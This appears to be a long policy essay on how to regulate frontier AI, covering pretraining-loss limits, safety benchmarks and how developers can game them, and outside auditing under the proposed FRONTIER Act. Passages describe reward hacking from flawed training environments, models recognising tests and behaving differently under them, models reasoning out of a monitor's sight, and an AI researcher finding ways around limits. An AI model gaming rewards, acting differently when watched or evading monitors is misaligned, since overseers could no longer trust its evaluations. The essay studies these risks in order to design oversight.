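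The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft has already measured its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test data and got a loss of 0.819. This result can be compared with OpenAI's because both companies split text into the same tokens. Other companies use different tokens, and a long token is harder to guess than a short one, so Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.8 nats per token and its tokens average four bytes, while another has a loss of 0.7 nats with three-byte tokens. The first model looks worse per token, but its loss is 0.29 bits per byte, against 0.34 for the second.

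### Why a limit on loss could stop the weaker model

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in the article that also disclosed how little training compute most of its 2026 models had used. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most obvious drawback concerns reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives the figures in this table, except for the limit of 0.89, which is invented.

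| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Allowed under a limit of 0.89? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit on loss stops GPT-4.5 because it predicts text better than o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, whose effects loss doesn't measure. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 (Anthropic uses a different scale) but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

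The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the index described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal tests, so its scores don't match the public ones, according to a page of notes entitled *Epoch AI*. The gaps between scores are also hard to interpret. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of the scale depends on modelling assumptions. But Kaplan's example relies only on the order of the models, and o3's 12-point lead probably doesn't depend on the choice of tests.

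A better defence of Pachocki is that GPT-4.5 was the stronger starting point. OpenAI made o1 and o3 by applying reinforcement learning to a model that predicted text about as well as GPT-4o. The same training would probably have produced a more capable model from GPT-4.5. A limit on loss restricts what a developer could build next, even when the model it blocks is currently less capable than one it allows.

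### More reinforcement learning instead

A developer that has reached a limit on loss will spend its money on training that the limit doesn't cover. It could take a smaller pretrained model and train it much harder with reinforcement learning, or even move some ordinary text prediction to after pretraining. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous than pretraining a bigger model. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it rewards its models. A mistake in one of them can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

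Kaplan supports this with misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four models that went through the same later training. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so better pretraining went with better behaviour. If size made no difference, the models would still fall into this exact order one time in 24. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to detect a test.

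Stronger pretraining also carries risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. Kaplan concedes this, and also that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. According to IT之家, he expects stronger monitoring models to compensate by catching specific acts, such as tampering with an evaluation.

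### Making a model look worse

A limit on loss does badly when judged by the easiest way to comply with it. Kaplan points out that neither customers nor a company's own staff want low loss for its own sake. A developer can change how it finishes pretraining, or train partly for some other objective, and end up with a higher loss and an equally good product. But to lower a general capability score, it has to make the product worse or lie about it.

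Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a post on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A developer could train a very capable model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would satisfy any limit.

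A company that did that would be caught, but there are probably subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to make its model predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text into tokens, but these changes would also raise the model's measured loss.

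They still consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. A company can argue for almost anything, but the loss is a definite number that others can measure again. They would support the proposal as it stands, with a reasonable third party judging compliance, because they think people would notice the worst abuses and amend the standard.

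Larsen and colleagues are more worried that a company barred from training a better model can keep discovering better training methods, which accumulate unused. If someone steals them, or the limit is relaxed, AI capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find a way around the limit.

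### Disagreements about the measure and about the goal

The two companies agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and Pachocki never proposed loss as the only measure. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan would also have developers pause after training each new model, before using it to build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance.

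More data, a shared test set and good auditors could settle most disputes about whether companies' losses can be compared and how easily companies could inflate them. The argument over GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to settle because it depends on what the limit is for. Someone who wants to cap what models can do now should object strongly to a rule that passes o3 and stops GPT-4.5, but someone who mainly fears unforeseen abilities, and believes they come from pretraining, might accept it.

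Larsen and colleagues have a third aim, to slow AI progress immediately. Two of Pachocki's difficulties, the unknown floor and the lack of any link to practical tasks, hardly matter for this aim, because both concern when to apply a limit and they would apply one now. A legislature that adopted a limit on loss without choosing among these aims could not tell later whether it had worked. It would also need to know whether a bigger pretrained model or heavier reinforcement learning carries more risk, which the companies haven't settled.

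### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A limit on loss is at least meant to measure only ability, but a minimum score on a safety test can end up measuring ability by accident. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examines this problem. The title is their term for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

They ran dozens of language models through general ability tests and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce each model's results to one ability score. That score captured roughly three quarters of the variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the ability score and the results of various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the models fall in the same order on the ability score and the safety test, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

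The correlation with general capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and about the same for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. For calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the correlation was above 0.9 on one common measure and only about 0.2 on another. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were less safe. A minimum score on TruthfulQA would have rewarded developers for training bigger models, while a rule that used the weapons test would have penalised them for it.

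The models in that study are long out of date, but the problem can be remedied. MASK, a test that Ren and another group of colleagues published in 2025, first establishes a model's beliefs by questioning it without pressure, then pressures it to contradict them. This measures honesty separately from knowledge. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA would have hidden.

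Anthropic's misbehaviour scores for its four models raise the same doubt today, since they improve steadily with ability. Better pretraining may make models easier to align, but the scores may also reflect only a better understanding of what the test measures. Before adopting any safety test, a regulator can repeat Ren's calculation on current models. If the correlation with ability is high, the test needs redesigning, or its scores should at least be compared between models of similar ability.

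### When the model knows it is a test

Volkswagen's emissions software is a classic case of a product that behaved differently under test. Laboratory tests put a car on rollers and follow a fixed schedule of speeds. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and turned them down on the road.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in normal driving. The engineers, who weren't looking for cheating, put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, taking one to Seattle and back. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat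 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made faulty instruments an unlikely explanation for the Volkswagens' results.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again and still found too much pollution. The company admitted cheating on the tests in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The European Union has since added a road test to the laboratory one. At first, it allowed new cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, because traffic, weather and hills make road measurements less exact.

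The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a language model can come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models get better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easily recognized as a test by the next. A regulator therefore can't rely on the same test for ten years, however good it is.

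OpenAI has made the equivalent of the road comparison for AI models. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, models that often reasoned about what a test was for did better in real use, where they respected warnings more often than in similar tests. What they thought the test was checking seems to explain part of the gap. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. However, a legal minimum depends on the actual level, not only the ranking. If the gap between test and use varies between models, a pass mark of 95 per cent won't correspond to the same behaviour in use for all of them.

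### How much compute the test allows

A test result also depends on how many tokens the model may process before the tester stops it. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the same models with a wide range of these token budgets. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

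Tests with small token budgets miss the most alarming abilities first, because long tasks need more tokens. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute also estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. For the best recent models on cybersecurity tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

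If a rule sets a ceiling on ability, a developer can easily comply by testing with a small compute budget. Under a rule that forbade models that could do eight hours of expert hacking, the same model could pass on a small budget and fail on a large one, and the developer could defend the small budget as normal practice. Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a budget that was adequate when the legislature wrote the rule will understate each new model's ability by more.

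AISI recommends reporting a curve of results against compute instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound. But extra compute doesn't help on every task. On a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

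### Criteria that a coin toss can defeat

A developer can meet some pass marks by combining models that each fail, and better testing can't fix this flaw. Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse at least 90 per cent of dangerous requests and answer at least 90 per cent of harmless ones, and a developer has two models that fail it. The strict model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests but answers only 82 per cent of harmless ones. The lax model refuses only 82 per cent of dangerous requests but answers 99 per cent of harmless ones. If the developer sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, the service scores 90.5 per cent on both counts and passes. Neither model has improved, and anyone with a dangerous request can keep asking until the lax one answers.

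Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, work out which criteria have this flaw when a regulator can see only a service's results and not the models behind it. They want a rule that leads every developer that fails the standard to stay out of the market and every developer that meets it to enter. They prove that such a rule exists only if any random mixture of failing results also fails and, as a technical condition, the set of failing results includes its own boundary. A checklist usually breaks the first condition, even if each item would be sound alone. So does a rule based on the user group the model serves worst, because a developer can mix models that are bad for different groups.

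A threshold on an average passes the test, since the average of a mixture can't exceed that of its best component. A regulator could therefore replace a worst-group rule with a threshold on a weighted average across groups. It could instead keep the checklist and also fail any scores that a mixture of failing models could produce. In the example, that means requiring the two percentages to add up to more than 190. A single model that scored 94 on both would then fail, although it met the original rule comfortably. The regulator has to either let some mixtures pass or fail some good models.

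For criteria that do satisfy the condition, Singh and colleagues describe a way to put the burden of proof on the developer. It pays a fee, which becomes its opening stake, and after each test result the regulator multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(h − τ)

Here h is the result, τ is the pass mark and λ is how boldly the developer chose to bet. With a pass mark of 90 per cent and λ set at 1, a correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.1. The stake grows by an average of 5 per cent a question if the model's true accuracy is 95 per cent, and shrinks by an average of 5 per cent if it is 85 per cent. The final stake, up to a cap, determines how much the developer may earn from its licence, so a developer that knows its model falls short expects to lose money by applying.

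The scheme assumes that companies respond to expected profit and that the test resembles real use, so it offers no protection against a model that behaves differently when tested. The theorem also raises a problem for the usual advice to set a separate minimum for each kind of precaution, as the European Commission did in its cloud purchasing, because a mixture of models can get around those minimums. The simplest solution is to give the regulator more access by requiring developers to submit every model behind a service for separate testing. The strict and the lax model would then each fail, and the regulator could keep the checklist.

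### Designing the test

The questions should be kept private, or developers will train on them, accidentally or deliberately. An independent body can hold the questions and replace some every year. That body should also limit repeat attempts. A model that would answer 88 per cent of all possible questions correctly has about a 22 per cent chance of passing a 200-question test with a pass mark of 90 per cent. If the developer may try five times with fresh questions and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 70 per cent. Requiring developers to register each attempt beforehand and report every result removes most of that advantage.

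Some testing should happen under real conditions. An evaluator can run the same measurement on realistic test cases and on a sample of actual use, as the West Virginia engineers did with their cars, and treat a large gap between the two results as a finding in itself. For abilities that nobody wants to observe in actual use, the nearest substitute is a controlled trial. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, to find out how much difference it makes. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a rule could reserve them for models that do worryingly well on cheaper tests.

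Several measures are better than one if they fail for different reasons. Pretraining loss is available early but doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A capability score after training does reflect them, but it comes later and depends on the testers' effort. Observations of real use are the most realistic but come later still. To look weaker on all three, a developer would have to spoil its pretraining figures, make its model underperform in the tests and then sell a worse product. The tests must also cover models that a company uses only internally. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model.

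Finally, every score should come with a statement of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. This includes the prompts, the tools and the software that lets a model work through a long task. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate predictions for low and high effort because the results differ so much. When a rule sets a maximum score, it could require testers to use at least as much effort and compute as the model's best-equipped users would, and to keep testing until the score stops rising. If the money runs out first, the regulator should treat the score as a minimum estimate, and the developer shouldn't be able to use it to prove that its model is below the limit.

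## Using a broad standard judged by outside experts

A test score means little until someone competent has judged how hard the testers tried. A legislature could go further and have outside experts judge compliance as a whole. The law would require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, without setting a number, and the experts would decide case by case whether each developer had done so. Lawyers call an open-ended duty like this a standard, as opposed to a rule such as a speed limit.

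The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising federal proposal so far, partly because it licenses assessors and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

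A broad standard removes the easiest kinds of gaming. A company has no ratio to inflate, and it gains nothing by relabeling its spam filter as safety research if the assessor can tell the difference. It can still hide evidence, choose a friendly assessor, or write a plan that is easy to comply with.

### Who works out what the law requires

Somebody has to decide what adequate care means for a particular model. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two kinds of law by who decides this and when. The government decides in advance for a rule, so rules take a lot of work to write. Under a standard, each company has to work out what the law means for its own plans, and a court or assessor has to work it out again when judging what the company did. Companies can also learn more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to do what the law intends.

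The choice then depends heavily on how often people will apply the law. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and r and s the costs of applying each one once, for company and government together. Over n applications the rule costs R + nr and the standard costs S + ns, so the rule is cheaper when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In an invented example, a good numerical rule on testing costs $30 million in research and consultation to write, and a standard costs $2 million. Each application then costs $0.5 million under the rule and $4 million under the standard. The rule is cheaper in total after eight applications. With five developers each assessed twice a year, that takes less than ten months.

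But n counts only the applications before the rule goes out of date. If new training methods make the required tests useless after six months, the government gets five uses out of each version, and the standard is cheaper. So a standard suits things that change quickly, such as which tests will reveal a dangerous ability, and a rule suits things that don't, such as the deadline for reporting an accident. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division, giving developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident but leaving the adequacy of their precautions to judgement.

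Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A tax code, for example, is a set of rules but is complex. If a compute threshold or a spending share is too crude, that alone is not a reason to switch to a standard, because the government could write a more detailed rule.

Timing is a bigger problem for AI because courts usually decide what a standard requires after someone has acted, which would be too late if the act caused a catastrophe. The bill therefore requires assessors to report at least every six months, and within seven days if they find that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds. If the reports are informative enough, other developers will also be able to learn from them what the standard requires, much as they would from published court decisions.

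### Making developers plan for their own risks

A regulator that can't say exactly what a company should do can still require the company to work it out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes this approach from requiring a particular technology or result. Its examples come from other industries, so they are only analogies for AI. For example, since the 1990s, American meat and poultry processors have had to identify the points where contamination could enter their food, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when something exceeds the limit.

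This approach works better when the government can't cheaply measure the results it cares about. Meat inspectors, for example, used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which was a poor way to find microbes. It also works better when companies differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technology would suit them all.

Frontier AI easily meets the first condition, because catastrophes are too rare to use as a measure of safety. The few frontier developers resemble one another more than meat plants and chemical works do, but their methods change so quickly that they probably meet the second condition too. Coglianese and Lazer also assume that the regulator understands the goal well enough to set criteria for good planning. That assumption is less likely to hold for AI, because specialists still disagree about what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe.

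Their model of the company's decision shows when a duty to plan is enough. Let Cₚ be the cost of planning and M the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which is negative if the plan costs more than it saves. P₁ is the expected penalty for not planning, and P₂ the expected penalty for planning but not following through. Once it has a plan, the company carries it out if

M > −P₂

If a firm expects to carry out its plan, it makes one when E(M) − Cₚ > −P₁, where E(M) is the gain it expects before studying the problem.

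When M is positive, the government only needs to make companies plan, because they will carry out the plans out of self-interest. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Protecting a model from theft may work the same way, since the company owns the model.

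Delaying a profitable release is different. Take a hypothetical plan that calls for a month's delay whenever a test gives an alarming result, and suppose a month costs the developer $200 million. M is then −$200 million, and the developer will wait only if it expects a penalty of more than $200 million. Leaving the delay out of the plan would be much cheaper. Coglianese and Lazer warn that if a government only makes companies carry out their plans, companies may avoid planning or hide what their planning turned up. A law that binds AI developers to their own published promises has some of this effect, because each further promise gives a developer another way to break the law.

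In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash take the cautious view that this approach can produce good results, but not large or reliable enough for it to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

### Following a plan and having a good one

The main AI safety laws already work largely by requiring developers to plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, secure their models and respond to incidents. Developers must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any.

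The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model with systemic risk. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate these models, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and can't find anyone qualified. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to the American state laws.

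A compliance auditor checks a company's records to see whether it followed its plan, while an adequacy assessor judges whether following the plan would keep the risk acceptably low. Suppose a framework promises to "test each new model for help with biological weapons and consider the results before release". A developer could run a short test, get an alarming result, discuss it for ten minutes, release the model anyway, and still pass an honest compliance audit.

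The FRONTIER Act covers compliance and adequacy in separate sections. Section 4 requires every large developer to hire an outsider each year to audit whether it followed its own framework. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls. Section 5 requires the very largest developers to also have a licensed organisation judge adequacy, including for models they use only internally. Developers in the middle tier need only the compliance audit. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for all frameworks, so middle-tier frameworks couldn't be empty, but no outsider would have to judge whether they were adequate.

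Compliance audits are still worth having. An excellent plan is useless if staff ignore it. Whether they follow it is a fairly factual question, so an auditor without deep technical knowledge can help answer it.

The bill defines precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This definition lets developers omit worthwhile safeguards. Suppose a model promises $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precautions count as adequate. Suppose also that a $20 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, reducing the expected harm by $5 billion. The definition doesn't require the developer to install it. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. A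 better definition would also require any further precaution that reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.

The developer also knows more than the assessor about the model's likely benefits and the cost of each precaution. It has reason to overstate the benefits, and under the better definition it would also have reason to overstate the costs.

Assessors still use metrics to apply the broad standard. An organisation that wants a licence as an assessor must tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, and how it will keep them up to date. Leaving these choices to assessors is sensible because they can revise their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. But a developer that learns the benchmarks can train for them, just as it could if they were in the law.

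### Why missing audits proved nothing in New York

New York City's law on hiring software shows how companies can meet a broadly worded law on paper, or avoid it altogether. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

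The investigators couldn't show that any employer was breaking the law, though nearly all appeared to be, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring, so two employers can use identical software and reach different answers. One that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say they aren't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role.

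A missing audit could therefore mean the employer has no such tool or considers its tool exempt. The employer might also still be looking for an auditor, or have seen the results and decided not to publish them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which the public can count only the employers that comply.

The audits that employers did post probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Each reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city doesn't require any particular ratio, but American regulators often suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result had good reason not to publish it, since doing so could invite a lawsuit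 under other laws.

The city was poorly equipped to find out more. The State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 employers' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. It had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025).

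The broad wording was not solely to blame, because the employers applied it to themselves and no expert checked their answers. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem, because coverage depends on compute, spending and revenue, and the Commerce Department must publish a list of the large developers that have registered. If a company on the list has published no framework, anyone can see that something is wrong.

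The problem could return when a developer modifies a model, though. The developer must publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a change significant enough to need a fresh risk assessment. If no report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the change was minor or the developer broke the law. The department has to write criteria for substantial modifications, and it should probably also require a short notice of any change the developer judged too small to report.

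### When the client chooses the auditor

Even real experts may give the wrong answer if they depend on the company they are judging. The best evidence is an analogy from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to submit yearly environmental audits, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The formal safeguards were respectable. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet an audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so presumably some auditors didn't take them.

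Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
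- an independent technical team made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings;
- from the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and suspiciously many of them fell just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

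The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which also faced the harshest penalties once the regulator could trust the reports. Few studies of auditing measure its effect on the harm that the rule is meant to reduce.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy itself helped. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

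Current AI proposals have borrowed only some of this.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer | Standard terms to prevent shopping for a friendly auditor |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer | Urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company |
| Rechecks | A random 20 per cent of readings | Only when the Commerce Department orders one | A separate body to audit the auditors |
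| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay | The assessor can lose its licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected | Auditors can lose their accreditation |

The bill also bars the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. Adequacy assessors must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They must also send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no official chance to soften it first. An assessor can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. But the bill protects licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which may attract more assessors but removes a reason for them to be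 careful.

A developer can still hire someone else next year. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition may well improve their methods, but in Gujarat the auditors competed for the plants' business, and the plants wanted a cheap audit that they would pass.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI because it needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. With three qualified organisations and five developers, assigning them at random is possible but gives little protection. It would be easier for the government to charge every covered developer a fee and pay the assessors from the common pool. The bill already has large developers pay fees for registration.

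Rechecking would need some adaptation for AI audits. If a recheck team has a one-in-five chance of repeating each reading, it has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of ten faked readings. A regulator that rechecked one in five AI audits would recheck perhaps one a year, so it should sample within each audit instead. It could rerun some of the tests and interview some of the same staff. It couldn't recheck the final verdict this way, because two honest experts can disagree from identical evidence about whether a risk is acceptable.

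### What the assessor sees and what the public reads

Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models' internals, the training process, how computing power is allocated and the records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. They describe four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any important deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach the top two levels, so for now even a good audit might not distinguish an honest company from a skilfully deceptive one.

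METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out an assessment inside Anthropic in 2026. An assessor inside a company can compare what the company publishes with what its staff and monitoring systems do, including with models that no customer has used. Someone testing only the released product could miss a serious weakness in how the company supervises its own AI agents.

The public sees less than the assessor did, because the company can redact what it considers sensitive. Some redactions are plainly right, because a description of how to get past a safeguard would help anyone trying to do so. But this means that a company can most easily justify withholding unrepaired weaknesses, which readers most need to know about. Without those passages, outside experts can't check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and other developers lose a possible precedent for what the assessor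 considers adequate.

The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, among other things. They would have to describe and justify what they removed, and the government could demand the full text of an adequacy report. If a federal or state official thought a redaction in that report was too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. It would also help if the assessor added a sentence saying whether the redactions change a reader's impression. This would reveal no secrets and would discourage companies from cutting only the embarrassing parts.

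### A 14-day wait with an exemption

A commitment can contain an exact number and still depend on judgement. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research, because a model with a hidden flaw could do more damage once it is helping to build its successor. Anyone with access to the company's logs can check whether it waited 14 days. But the commitment has an exemption, and Anthropic itself interprets what the exemption covers.

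How much the commitment restrains the company therefore depends on the exemption. Suppose a developer must wait 14 days before using a new model, except for urgent safety work. On day three, its researchers want to use the model to repair a fault in the training software that affects both safety tests and capability research. A manager under pressure could sincerely call the repair safety work, and do the same for a similar repair the following month. Over time, sincere decisions like these could extend the exemption to most of what the researchers wanted to do.

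A compliance auditor would find that the developer either waited 14 days or invoked the exemption, and would probably pass the developer. Only an assessor with authority to question the developer's interpretation could object. The developer could make the exemption easier to assess by recording each use in advance, with the reason and the approver's name, and giving the assessor the full list. If the exemption covered 2 of 20 requests, it was probably a real exception, but if it covered 17, the developer rarely waited.

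### Discretion, delay and the shortage of assessors

A broad standard takes longer to start working than a compute threshold, which can apply on the day the law takes effect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing regulations. Developers would then have a grace period of up to a year, starting when the first assessor with room for a client got its licence. The first adequacy assessments might not begin until about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if good applicants for licences were slow to appear. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time.

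A shortage of assessors would also weaken the threat to remove a bad one. If only two organisations held licences, revoking one's licence would leave every developer dependent on the other, so officials would be reluctant to do it. Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, have worked for them, or would like to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and assessors, in both directions. These would protect independence but shrink the supply of assessors further, at least at first.

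The bill would override state auditing laws, so states could do little if the federal assessors were too friendly to developers. Capture occurs when a regulator or assessor comes to serve the industry it oversees, and Congress has more reason to worry about it when creating a single system than when several systems compete. The bill does require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of assessors, their capacity and their independence, so Congress would at least learn of the problem.

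Discretion can be unfair to developers too. Two assessors might reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguards, and a company can't know in advance which conclusion its own assessor will reach. An assessor that fears losing its licence might demand expensive precautions of little value. A rich company can pay lawyers and engineers to contest those demands, while a smaller one may just comply. With a numerical limit, both can look up what the law requires before they spend anything.

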